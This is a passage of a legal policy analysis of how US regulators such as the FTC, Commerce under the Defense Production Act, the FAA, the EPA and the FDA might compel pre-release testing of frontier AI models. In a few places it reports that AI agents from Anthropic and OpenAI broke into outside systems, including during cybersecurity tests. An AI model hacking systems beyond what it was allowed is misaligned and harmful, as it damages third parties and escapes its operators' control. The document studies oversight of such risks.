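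Several of the incidents involved unreleased models that companies were still testing. The FTC can therefore investigate a model before release if it has already harmed someone outside the company. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He said logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, the companies will find it harder to blame the model. Liability of this kind would give them a reason to test more carefully, but it would not oblige them to test more often.

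On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though a spokesperson did not name them. Anthropic filed that day to sell shares to the public and warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

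The inquiry also includes METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyze incidents with their agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). METR's files could show the FTC what the group found and how much access the companies gave it. Evaluators may become more careful about what they write down if they expect a regulator to read it.

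Infobae reported that by 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and no date for the testimony. No public charges appear to have followed by early December. At a Senate hearing around then, Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work and is Trump's nominee for a seat on the commission, declined to discuss non-public investigations when asked about Google's AI features in schools. Only two of the commission's five seats are filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. The two members can still act, and they approved the October pricing orders 2–0.

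Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced that all AI companies must report security incidents immediately and fix the causes. The FTC could give part of that announcement legal force by ordering developers to file special reports under section 6(b). But such reports would describe incidents after they happened and would not replace testing before release.

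### Acting before release

The FTC's ordinary procedure is too slow to stop a release planned for next month. Under section 5, the agency must issue a complaint and hold a hearing at least 30 days later before it can order a company to stop a violation. The company can then ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Section 13(b) is faster because it lets the FTC go straight to a district court if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law it enforces. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win, weighs the public interest, and can issue a temporary order after giving the company notice. If the FTC hasn't yet filed its own complaint, it must do so within at most 20 days or the order lapses.

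A release scheduled for a known date is imminent enough to meet the "about to" requirement. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia read the phrase to cover existing or impending conduct, and rejected a case about conduct that had ended years earlier. The FTC would have difficulty showing that the release would violate the law, because no provision of the FTC Act prohibits selling an untested model. It would have to prove that the release itself was unfair or deceptive.

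A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack couldn't have avoided the injury by choosing another chatbot. But the FTC also has to show that such an injury is likely, and for a new model the best evidence would come from the test that the developer refuses to run. The agency would have to rely on other evidence, such as an earlier model's record, an employee's warning or the developer's unpublished results. Even then, a judge would weigh the danger against the model's benefits to its users, who may number in the millions.

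Congress allows the FTC to consider public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the primary basis for that finding. The FTC therefore can't declare a refusal to cooperate unfair primarily on the basis of Executive Order 14409 or the White House accord.

Supporters of a broader reading could cite the FTC's data security cases, in which it treated a failure to take reasonable precautions as unfair. They might also cite *International Harvester* (1984), in which the commission found it unfair for a tractor maker not to warn owners adequately that hot fuel could spray out and burn the driver. But that company knew about the danger from actual accidents. A developer that releases a model without knowing what it can do may be more reckless, but the FTC would have less evidence to show a judge.

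To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If a developer promises nothing about testing, its silence about whether it ran any tests probably isn't enough. The FTC would have a better case if the developer's own results showed a serious danger to users and it didn't disclose that danger, because the omission might be misleading.

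### An example of false advertising

Suppose the refusing developer starts advertising 30 days before release. It tells customers on its website that independent experts spent two weeks trying to make the model break into a company network and failed. No such trial took place, and on day 5 a former employee reports this to the FTC.

The FTC can serve a civil investigative demand for the experts' names, their contract and the test logs. If the company admits that it has none of these, the FTC can use that admission as proof. If the company petitions to delay its answer, the FTC can still sue under section 13(b) using the former employee's evidence. It doesn't need to show that the model is dangerous, because the claim is false whether or not the model could break into the network. The deception is also ongoing, so the case doesn't depend on what "about to violate" means.

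If a judge ruled for the FTC on day 20, the order would naturally require the company to remove the claim and perhaps to tell customers who saw it that no test took place. The FTC could ask the judge to delay sales until the company had done this, and a short delay might be reasonable if many customers had ordered the model because of the claim. A ban on release until someone tests the model would be much harder to justify, because the company's violation was lying about a test rather than failing to run one. Once it had removed the claim and notified its customers, the company could release the untested model on day 30.

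An order might also forbid the company from making future safety claims without reliable evidence. The FTC often includes terms like this in advertising cases, and it has long taken the view that a company needs a reasonable basis for factual claims before it makes them. A developer would then have to test its models before advertising their safety, but it could avoid this requirement by making no safety claims.

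The FTC's authority over deception gives developers an incentive to say less about their testing, because the FTC can check public statements and a company that publishes nothing is harder to accuse. Customers can counteract this incentive by refusing to buy models without safety claims. Large business customers may well do so, though the FTC Act doesn't require it.

### Testing duties after a violation

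The FTC can get a binding promise to test by settling a case. The best-known AI example is its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers as a result. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

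Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years. If it later adopts that or a similar biometric security system, it must test the system before deployment and at least once a year afterward, under conditions close to those of actual use. It must shut the system down if it can't control the risks to customers. These terms require Rite Aid to produce new test results before using such a system, and a court can punish a violation.

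They bind only Rite Aid. When the FTC wins a contested case and issues a final order, it can sometimes seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. Congress excluded consent orders, which settle the FTC's own administrative cases, from that power. A settlement in which one AI developer promised to test every model would therefore not require its competitors to do the same.

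The current inquiry could end in a settlement of this kind. If the FTC concluded that Anthropic or OpenAI had acted unfairly when their agents broke into other systems, it could propose terms that required outside testing of every new model before release. FTC orders commonly last 20 years. Because both companies can afford a trial, the agency would need evidence of a violation strong enough to make them prefer a settlement.

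If a company contested the FTC's case and lost, the FTC would have to word its order precisely. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to overhaul its data security to meet a standard of reasonableness, because the order didn't identify specific acts to stop or perform. An order to test AI models "adequately" would be open to the same objection. An order that named the tests would be easier to enforce, but the tests might be obsolete within a year or two.

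None of this would let the FTC compel testing by a developer that refuses it and hasn't been accused of anything, because the agency would need to find a violation before it could seek an order.

### A testing rule under section 18

Section 18 is the only part of the FTC Act that might let the agency require every developer to test its models. It allows the FTC to write rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive, and those rules "may include requirements prescribed for the purpose of preventing such acts". The FTC could try to define releasing a frontier model without a specified test as unfair. Such a rule would require developers to produce new test results before release. A company that knowingly violated it would owe up to $10,000 per violation under the Act's text, or more than $53,000 after the 2025 inflation adjustment. Each day of a continuing violation would count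 as a separate violation.

The FTC would first have to show that untested releases meet the legal definition of unfairness. Before formally proposing a rule, it must also have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, based on its own past orders or other evidence of a widespread pattern. Five leading developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models, so their lawyers could argue that untested releases are the exception. The FTC might answer that those companies can withdraw at any time and that CAISI doesn't necessarily test every model, but it would need evidence from across the industry. It could collect this with 6(b) orders, which would add months.

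Section 18 also forbids rules about "the development and utilization of the standards and certification activities". A developer might use this against a rule requiring it to follow a private testing standard or get a certificate from an outside auditor. The FTC could reply that Congress meant to protect the organizations that write standards and issue certificates, and that a rule about releasing models would not regulate them. This reply seems sound for a rule that only requires a test, but less so for one that also dictates how private certifiers must work.

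Then comes the procedure. The FTC has to:

- publish an advance notice that describes the problem and possible rules, invite responses, and send the notice to two congressional committees;
- send the committees the proposed rule 30 days before publishing it, then publish it with reasons and take written comments;
- offer an informal hearing, where interested parties can cross-examine witnesses if important facts are in dispute;
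- issue the final rule with a statement on how common the practice is, why it is unfair and what the rule will do to the economy.

Anyone affected then has 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal appeals court. The court can strike it down if the record lacks substantial evidence for it, or if the FTC wrongly limited cross-examination on a fact that mattered. With frontier models, nearly every fact would be disputed, from how likely an attack is to whether the proposed test can predict one.

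Bullock and colleagues judged in 2024 that the government was unlikely to use the FTC's consumer protection powers to license AI models, but might use them to track models. The agency's rulemaking record supports the first part of that judgment. Its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, which few people opposed, took a little over two years, from advance notice in December 2021 to the final version in February 2024. Its rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel took about five years. A federal appeals court struck that rule down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis.

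## Reporting test results under the Defense Production Act

A reporting requirement that lasted about a year is the closest the federal government has come to imposing a general duty about frontier-model testing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department began using the Defense Production Act to order developers of the largest models to hand over their safety test results. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind those demands. The revocation left the Act itself unchanged, since only Congress can amend it, so the department could in principle send similar demands again.

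### What section 705 reaches

Congress passed the Act in 1950 so the government could get what it needed from private industry during the Korean War. Title I lets the president make companies accept defense contracts and fill them first. Title III funds production capacity, including $42 million in October 2026 for a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Section 705, one of the general provisions in Title VII, gives the government power to gather information.

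Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may take sworn testimony, require people to keep records and submit reports, and inspect their "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Department exercises this power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls.

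The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforcing or administering the Act. That ties every demand to the Act's subject, the ability of US industry to support national defense. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of what the country's industrial base can do. BIS mostly uses section 705 for these studies, sending a questionnaire to the companies in one industry. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America listed a plan by BIS and the Pentagon to survey about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing for defense. Bullock and colleagues found that, as of mid-2024, BIS had last assessed the US artificial intelligence industry in 1994.

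Before BIS can use this power, an official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer that cooperates with CAISI could use the second condition to object to a duplicate request, since CAISI is in the same department as BIS. The refusing developer couldn't make that objection because it has given the government no data.

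Willfully failing to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing law probably raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000. Neither fine would worry a frontier developer much, but its executives might worry about prison.

The government can also go to court. If someone refuses a subpoena, a district judge can order testimony or documents and punish disobedience as contempt. Section 706 applies more broadly, to any violation of the Act, including one that a person "is about to" commit. Once the government shows such a violation, the court "shall" grant an injunction or another order. Judges still have some discretion, because the Supreme Court in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) read nearly identical language in a wartime price-control law as leaving them free to refuse an injunction.

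When time is short, section 705 is a better tool than the FTC's because it doesn't require the government to suspect a violation of any law and has no petition procedure that pauses the deadline. Suppose BIS orders the refusing developer on day 1 to send all its test reports by day 10. If the company refuses, government lawyers can be in court on day 11, almost three weeks before release. But they would be asking the judge to enforce the demand for reports. Releasing the model doesn't violate section 705, so the judge would have little reason to delay the release.

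The recipient of a demand can ask for confidential treatment. Officials may then disclose the information only if the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model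 met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing those abilities.

That definition is hard to apply to a model that is still being trained, so the order added a temporary measure based on the amount of computation used in training. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model of this type might help someone design a pathogen. Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass 10^26. By most outside estimates, no model on sale in October 2023 had reached that level, so officials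 were aiming at the next generation.

Covered companies had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the models' weights, and how they secured them;
- how the models performed in red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done in response.

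The third item specified which test results companies had to report. NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing, and companies would then report results from testing based on it. Until then, they had to report any red-team testing they "conducted" in certain areas, including whether a model made biological weapons easier to acquire, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

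The order did not name the section of the Act it relied on. Bullock and colleagues concluded that it relied mainly on section 705, because it repeated that section's phrase about information, reports and records. They also cited Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. In January 2024 she described the measure as a survey that required companies to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data.

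### From the first demands to the proposed rule

Commerce had begun making its demands by 29 January 2024, about when the 90 days ran out. It announced this in social media posts and published neither the questions nor the names of the companies. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But the companies did not yet have to meet a common standard for their tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). They had committed only to broad categories of testing.

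On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to turn these demands into a regular system. Every quarter, a US company would have to notify BIS if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have the same duty. BIS would then send questions on the three subjects from Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

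A quarterly schedule doesn't fit well with a duty to report before release. The notice for January to March was due on 15 April. Suppose a company answered BIS's questions in mid-February, tested a new model on 20 February and released it on 1 March. Under the quarterly schedule, BIS might not have received the test results until May. BIS could have asked for them sooner, but the rule did not require a developer to wait for BIS to read its report before releasing a model.

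The public comment period closed in October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his AI policy. BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule or formally withdrawn it. A proposed rule is not binding, so developers do not have to file the quarterly reports it describes.

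BIS could send AI developers a new questionnaire without another executive order, because the 2012 order is still in force and BIS already has general regulations for industry surveys. A permanent reporting rule would take longer, because the Act generally requires at least 30 days for public comment. The present administration has instead chosen a voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409.

### Reporting a test, running a test and handing over a model

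The text of Biden's order supports something narrower than a testing mandate, though people often describe it as one. Ball and Frazier, for instance, write that Biden used the Act "to require AI model testing". A government could impose any of three duties on a developer to learn whether its model can break into a company network.

Biden's order clearly required developers to report the results of tests they had already run. For example, a developer that had spent two weeks having its model attack a simulated network had to tell the Commerce Department the results.

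The second is to run a test that the government specifies. The order did not expressly require this. It came closest in its reference to results from testing "based on" NIST's guidance, which could be read as implying a duty to run such tests, since a company can't report results without them. But the order described the guidance as a way to help developers test, and until the guidance existed, the duty covered only testing that a company had conducted. If Biden had wanted to force developers to run particular tests, he could have added a sentence requiring them. Commerce could still have learned a good deal from a company that had run none, because officials would have known where to look if the company answered "we did not test for this."

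The third is to hand over the model or give government evaluators access to it. Biden's order did not require this. Companies had to report who possessed the weights and how they protected them, but they could do so without sharing the weights. The agreements that gave the government's AI safety institute access to models in August 2024 were voluntary, even though the reporting duty was in force then. That suggests officials didn't think the duty already gave them access.

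The 2023 duty met two of the four conditions for compelled testing. It applied to every developer above the threshold, whether or not it sold anything to the government, and refusing to comply was a crime. Whether the duty applied before release depended on when Commerce asked. It failed the fourth condition because a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

### The case for a broader reading

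An argument that the government could also use section 705 to impose the other two duties needs five premises. Bullock and colleagues defend the first three, which they use to support the reporting duty. The last two go beyond their argument.

1. **Frontier models are a matter of national defense.** Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defense several times. It now includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes. A model that can break into a power company's network plainly affects critical infrastructure. Federal lists of technologies important to national security also include advanced AI and safe AI.
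2. **The government doesn't need an emergency.** Section 705 applies whenever the president considers information necessary or appropriate to administering the Act. At most, Bullock and colleagues think, it has to be relevant to national defense.
3. **Safety is part of production.** They argue that safety testing belongs to a sophisticated manufacturing process as much as shaping plastic or machining metal does. They also have a precedent. In 2018 BIS used section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17, a military transport plane, and its report spent more than ten pages on what suppliers paid for physical and computer security.
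4. **The government may require information that a company doesn't have yet.** Section 705 lets it demand reports and the "keeping" of records, so it can impose duties about the future. Companies answering BIS surveys often have to work out figures they had never calculated.
5. **Inspecting property includes running it.** A model's weights are the developer's property. Looking at billions of numbers in a file reveals almost nothing about whether a model can write attack code, so an inspector would have to run the model to inspect it in any useful sense.

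The first three premises are strong, and together they probably justify a demand for existing test results. The first premise is weakest in its step from national defense in general to the administration of this particular Act. A government lawyer could support that step by pointing out that the military may want models that are good at hacking. A test of whether a model can break into a network would then measure what the industry can supply, which is the subject of the 2003 amendment on industry studies. This argument is weaker if officials have already announced that they want the test to decide whether the public should get the model.

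The fourth premise has the same problem as the FTC's power to demand special reports, because a developer that never ran the network trial can truthfully report that it didn't. Record-keeping doesn't help the government much either, because a duty to keep records of tests does not naturally include a duty to run them. A court that accepted this premise would let the government order almost any experiment at a private company by asking for a report on the outcome.

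The fifth is more promising because it gives the government an express right to inspect property, which the FTC Act does not. If BIS may enter a factory and examine a machine, it seems odd that it couldn't ask to see the machine working. The developer would reply that Congress put "property" next to "premises" in 1950, when it had factories and warehouses in mind, and that inspecting something is different from testing it. Both arguments have merit. A judge might well allow officials to watch the model perform a few tasks on the company's own computers, but two weeks of trying to make it break into a network would be much harder to call an inspection.

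Even if a judge accepted all five premises, section 705 would not oblige a developer to make a version of its model with reduced safeguards, which evaluators often want. If the developer already has such a version for its own research, that version is also property, and the same argument for inspecting it applies.

### Objections to using the Act

Ball and Frazier reject the Act as a basis for mandatory vetting. They argue that Congress meant the Act to make industry produce what the country needed in an emergency, and that vetting has little direct connection to a specific defense effort or to the industrial base. They call Title VII, which contains section 705, a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act, and argue that Congress gave it a marginal role. In their view, section 705's information power exists to find weak points in supply chains that could matter in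 a war. They conclude that forcing a developer to disclose a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

Their argument is persuasive against compelled testing of the model itself. Section 705 exists to support the rest of the Act, so anyone who reads it as a power to examine every new frontier model has to explain which other part of the Act the examination would support. The argument is weaker against a duty to report existing results, because Congress wrote the information power in broad terms, and a provision's secondary role does not necessarily narrow its meaning. The 2018 aircraft study also shows that BIS treated security as part of an industry's condition well before anyone applied the Act to frontier models.

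Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists also questioned whether the 2023 order was lawful, as did 20 states in a filing with NIST. Critics raised two other objections: that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both legally dubious, and they are clearly right about the second, because section 705 doesn't mention an emergency. The first is stronger against a testing order than against a questionnaire, because a company that has to give evaluators its model and its engineers for two weeks may have to postpone a release, while filling in a form doesn't restrict production.

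A better objection comes from how earlier presidents used the power. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that collecting data on the industrial base in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. His remark isn't binding, but Bullock and colleagues, who thought the reporting duty defensible, still considered it unusually aggressive for peacetime. They also noted that earlier BIS surveys had each covered an industry at one moment, while Biden's order required reports indefinitely. A court could treat that history as a sign that Congress never meant to grant broader power, particularly if it applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency can use a power of vast importance.

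No court settled these questions. As of July 2024 nobody had sued over the reporting duty, and Trump's revocation of the executive order six months later removed the need to. Companies had little reason to sue because they were already running tests, and sending the results to Commerce was far easier than fighting publicly over whether they had to. A developer ordered to give up its weights would have a much stronger reason to sue.

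### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress sometimes misses the deadline, and the temporary provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived them until 30 January 2026 and later extended them to 30 September, according to the Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

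Section 705 is temporary. The sunset clause ends all of Title VII except three sections, and section 705 is not one of them. PolicyRisk's *Termination of Chapter* (2026) reproduces the clause as it stood in April.

Trump signed the latest extension, part of the short-term funding law H.R. 6500, on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programs that the signed law extended. Section 705 is therefore still in force in early December 2026, days before it is due to expire.

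Government funding runs out on the same day. In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) described another short extension, possibly into January or March, as one of the most likely outcomes. A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, is also before Congress, and a House committee approved it 41–0 in April. It would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for defying section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000. The bill had no Senate counterpart as of August. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the bill would restrict the collection of sensitive personal information but would not add a power to order tests.

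If Congress missed the deadline, government lawyers could still try to use section 705. By its wording, the power lasts while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would extend it to December 2028. The developer would answer that Congress listed the provisions that outlive the sunset and left section 705 off the list. The developer's reading seems better, and a note in the U.S. Code also cites the sunset clause for the section's termination. But that reading gives the two-year phrase no effect, and courts dislike interpreting statutes that way.

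Whether the government can prosecute a developer for refusing may depend on when the reports are due. Suppose BIS orders a developer on 3 December to send its test reports by 10 December, and the developer willfully refuses. The government could prosecute it even if the Act lapsed the next day, because section 706 preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before a lapse. If the deadline were instead 15 December and Congress had not renewed the Act by then, the developer could argue that nobody had the power to demand the reports on the day they were due.

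## Regulators that approve or test products before sale

The Defense Production Act is a poor basis for ordering a new test, but some federal agencies routinely require new tests under other statutes. For example, a company must test a new kind of heart valve and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the valve may be sold. Congress gave each of these agencies authority over a kind of product named in a statute. A lawyer who wanted to apply one of these statutes to an AI model would have to show that the model is a "device", an "aircraft" or another product in this table.

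| Agency | Word in the statute | Who runs the tests | What the law requires before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | "device" | The manufacturer | FDA review, for most devices of higher risk |
| Federal Aviation Administration | "aircraft" | The manufacturer or the agency | Approval of the design before normal use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | "chemical substance" | The manufacturer or processor | Tests, if the agency orders them |
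| Consumer Product Safety Commission | "consumer product" | An outside laboratory, for children's products | A certificate based on the laboratory's results |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | "motor vehicle" | The manufacturer, as it sees fit | The manufacturer's own certificate |

### Aircraft, chemicals, toys and cars

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the clearest power to order tests. It approves the design of a new aircraft by issuing a type certificate, and under 49 U.S.C. 44704 it "shall make, or require the applicant to make," the tests it considers necessary for safety. Airlines can't normally fly a plane whose design has no certificate, so a manufacturer that refuses the tests has almost no buyers.

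Congress defined an aircraft as a contrivance "invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air", which doesn't describe an AI model. The government would have a stronger case for calling a model an "appliance", a separate term for equipment that someone uses, or could use, to control an aircraft in flight. A frontier model might well be capable of that, but so might a laptop, and Congress's examples are parachutes, communication equipment and other mechanisms attached to the aircraft. Even an appliance needs its own type certificate only if the FAA has listed it in a regulation. If a manufacturer put a model in a cockpit, the FAA could demand months of tests on it there, but the developer could meanwhile offer the same model to the public as a chatbot without asking the FAA.

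The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a testing power that would suit frontier models better, but it covers only chemicals. Under section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (15 U.S.C. 2603), the EPA can order tests without first proving that a substance is dangerous, so it avoids the Federal Trade Commission's problem with unfairness. It can require tests if it finds that a substance "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing information isn't enough to judge the risk, and that testing is necessary to fill the gap. The requirement can apply even to companies that only intend to make the substance. Since 2016 the EPA has been able to require tests by order, without first writing a rule.

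Courts require fairly little suspicion of danger before the EPA can order tests. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington let the agency demand tests when it had a "more-than-theoretical" basis for thinking a substance dangerous. The EPA still has to show its evidence. In *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024), the same court threw out an order to test a solvent's effects on birds because the agency had not adequately supported its need for the study. Under a similar law for AI, the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 would be a good reason to test the next model from the same company.

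But a chemical substance must have "a particular molecular identity", which a model lacks. Of the five terms in the table, this one would be the hardest for a government lawyer to apply to a model. If someone used a model to design a new solvent, the EPA could order tests on the solvent but not on the model.

Under 15 U.S.C. 2063, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces, a company that makes or imports a children's product covered by a children's safety rule must have samples tested by a laboratory the CPSC has accepted, and then certify that the product passed. Congress added this requirement in 2008, after a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint. The company chooses and pays the laboratory, much as companies choose their own auditors under the White House accord. Unlike the accord, the law lets the CPSC withdraw its acceptance of a bad laboratory, and it sets extra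 conditions for manufacturer-owned laboratories to protect their staff from pressure.

A consumer product is an "article" that consumers use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. A model with no physical form probably isn't an article, though software inside a toy is part of one. If a company sold a talking teddy bear that ran on a frontier model, the laboratory testing the bear would check it for lead and for small parts that could choke a child. It wouldn't check what the bear tells children, because no children's product safety rule covers that. A model that a developer releases for everyone isn't a children's product, which Congress defined as one primarily for children aged 12 or under.

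The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars but doesn't approve them. Under 49 U.S.C. 30115, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the standards. It doesn't have to run the agency's tests first, and can rely on simulations or engineering analysis if it takes reasonable care. NHTSA buys and tests some cars itself, and can order a recall if one breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect. This arrangement doesn't meet the third condition for compelled testing, because a manufacturer may lawfully certify a car without producing the results the agency would have wanted.

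The law defines a motor vehicle as one built primarily for public roads, so an AI model isn't one. The law also covers vehicle parts, and in 2016 NHTSA took the position that software can count as a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by updating their driver-assistance software over the internet. A recall could work equally well for a model that a developer runs on its own servers, but it would do little about a model whose weights the developer had published, because people would keep their copies.

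### How the FDA decides what is a device

"Device" is the most promising of these words because Congress defined it mainly by purpose. Under 21 U.S.C. 321(h), it includes a machine or "other similar or related article" intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA has long applied this definition to software. Congress accepted that in 2016 by excluding several kinds of software from the definition, which would have been unnecessary if software could never be a device.

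Under 21 U.S.C. 360c, the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, go on sale without review. For most class II devices, the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval under 21 U.S.C. 360e, which requires the maker to give the FDA full reports of its studies and show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A new device with no equivalent starts in class III automatically, although its maker can ask the FDA for a lower class.

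Selling a class III device without the approval it needs is a crime, and the FDA can ask a court to stop the sale or seize the product. For these devices, the law meets all four conditions for compelled testing. It binds every manufacturer, applies before sale, requires new results if the old ones aren't good enough, and punishes anyone who ignores it.

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, which the FDA's regulation (21 CFR 801.4) defines as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labeling. The agency can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, remarks by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company sells it. A steel blade is a medical device if its maker sells it for surgery, but not if its maker sells the same blade for chopping vegetables.

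Some medical software is exempt even though its maker plainly intends it for medicine. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the exemption that matters most for chatbots. Software must meet all four of these criteria to qualify:

- it doesn't acquire or analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
- it displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies;
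- it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional;
- it lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA had revised this guidance earlier the same month, together with its policy on wellness products. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, presented the revisions as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) pointed out that neither document mentioned AI specifically. Guidance doesn't bind anyone, and the exemption itself is in the statute.

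### A chatbot sold for diagnosis

If the refusing developer sold its new model only as a medical chatbot, with the slogan "Describe your symptoms and find out what's wrong," the chatbot would be a device. The exemption would not apply because the users would be patients, not health care professionals.

The company might avoid review by selling to doctors instead. A chatbot that worked only with text and showed the studies behind each suggestion might meet all four criteria for the exemption, in which case it would not be a device. If doctors could also upload a phone photo of a suspicious mole and ask what it was, the exemption would not cover that function, because the FDA counts any image that software analyzes for a medical purpose as a medical image. Congress also let the FDA bring exempt software back under regulation if, after giving notice and taking comments, the agency finds that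 the software would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

The patient version could not lawfully go on sale in 30 days. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI. The chatbot would therefore probably have no authorized equivalent and would start in class III. By statute the FDA has 180 days to decide on a premarket approval application, or 120 days to decide on a request for a lower class, and the company has to finish its studies before either period starts. The agency can relax these requirements. It has admitted some generative AI products, including a therapy service that calls patients with an AI voice, to a pilot program in which companies collect data from real use without first getting authorization.

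The FDA hasn't settled what tests such a chatbot should have to pass. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather ideas, and the paper sets no requirements. The agency suggests judging risk by how much harm a wrong answer could do and by how far the software directs or takes action, from giving general information to acting on its own. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that software that calculates a patient's future risk of heart trouble is less directive than software that sends the patient to an emergency room.

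Testing would then resemble the way hospitals assess doctors. The company would first test the chatbot on benchmarks of medical knowledge, communication and safe behavior, with the scoring rules and pass marks fixed in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). It would then confirm the results in conditions close to real practice, for example through "shadow deployment", in which the chatbot gives answers during a hospital's normal work but nobody uses them to treat patients. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the company monitored the product closely afterward, because nobody can test every question a patient might type.

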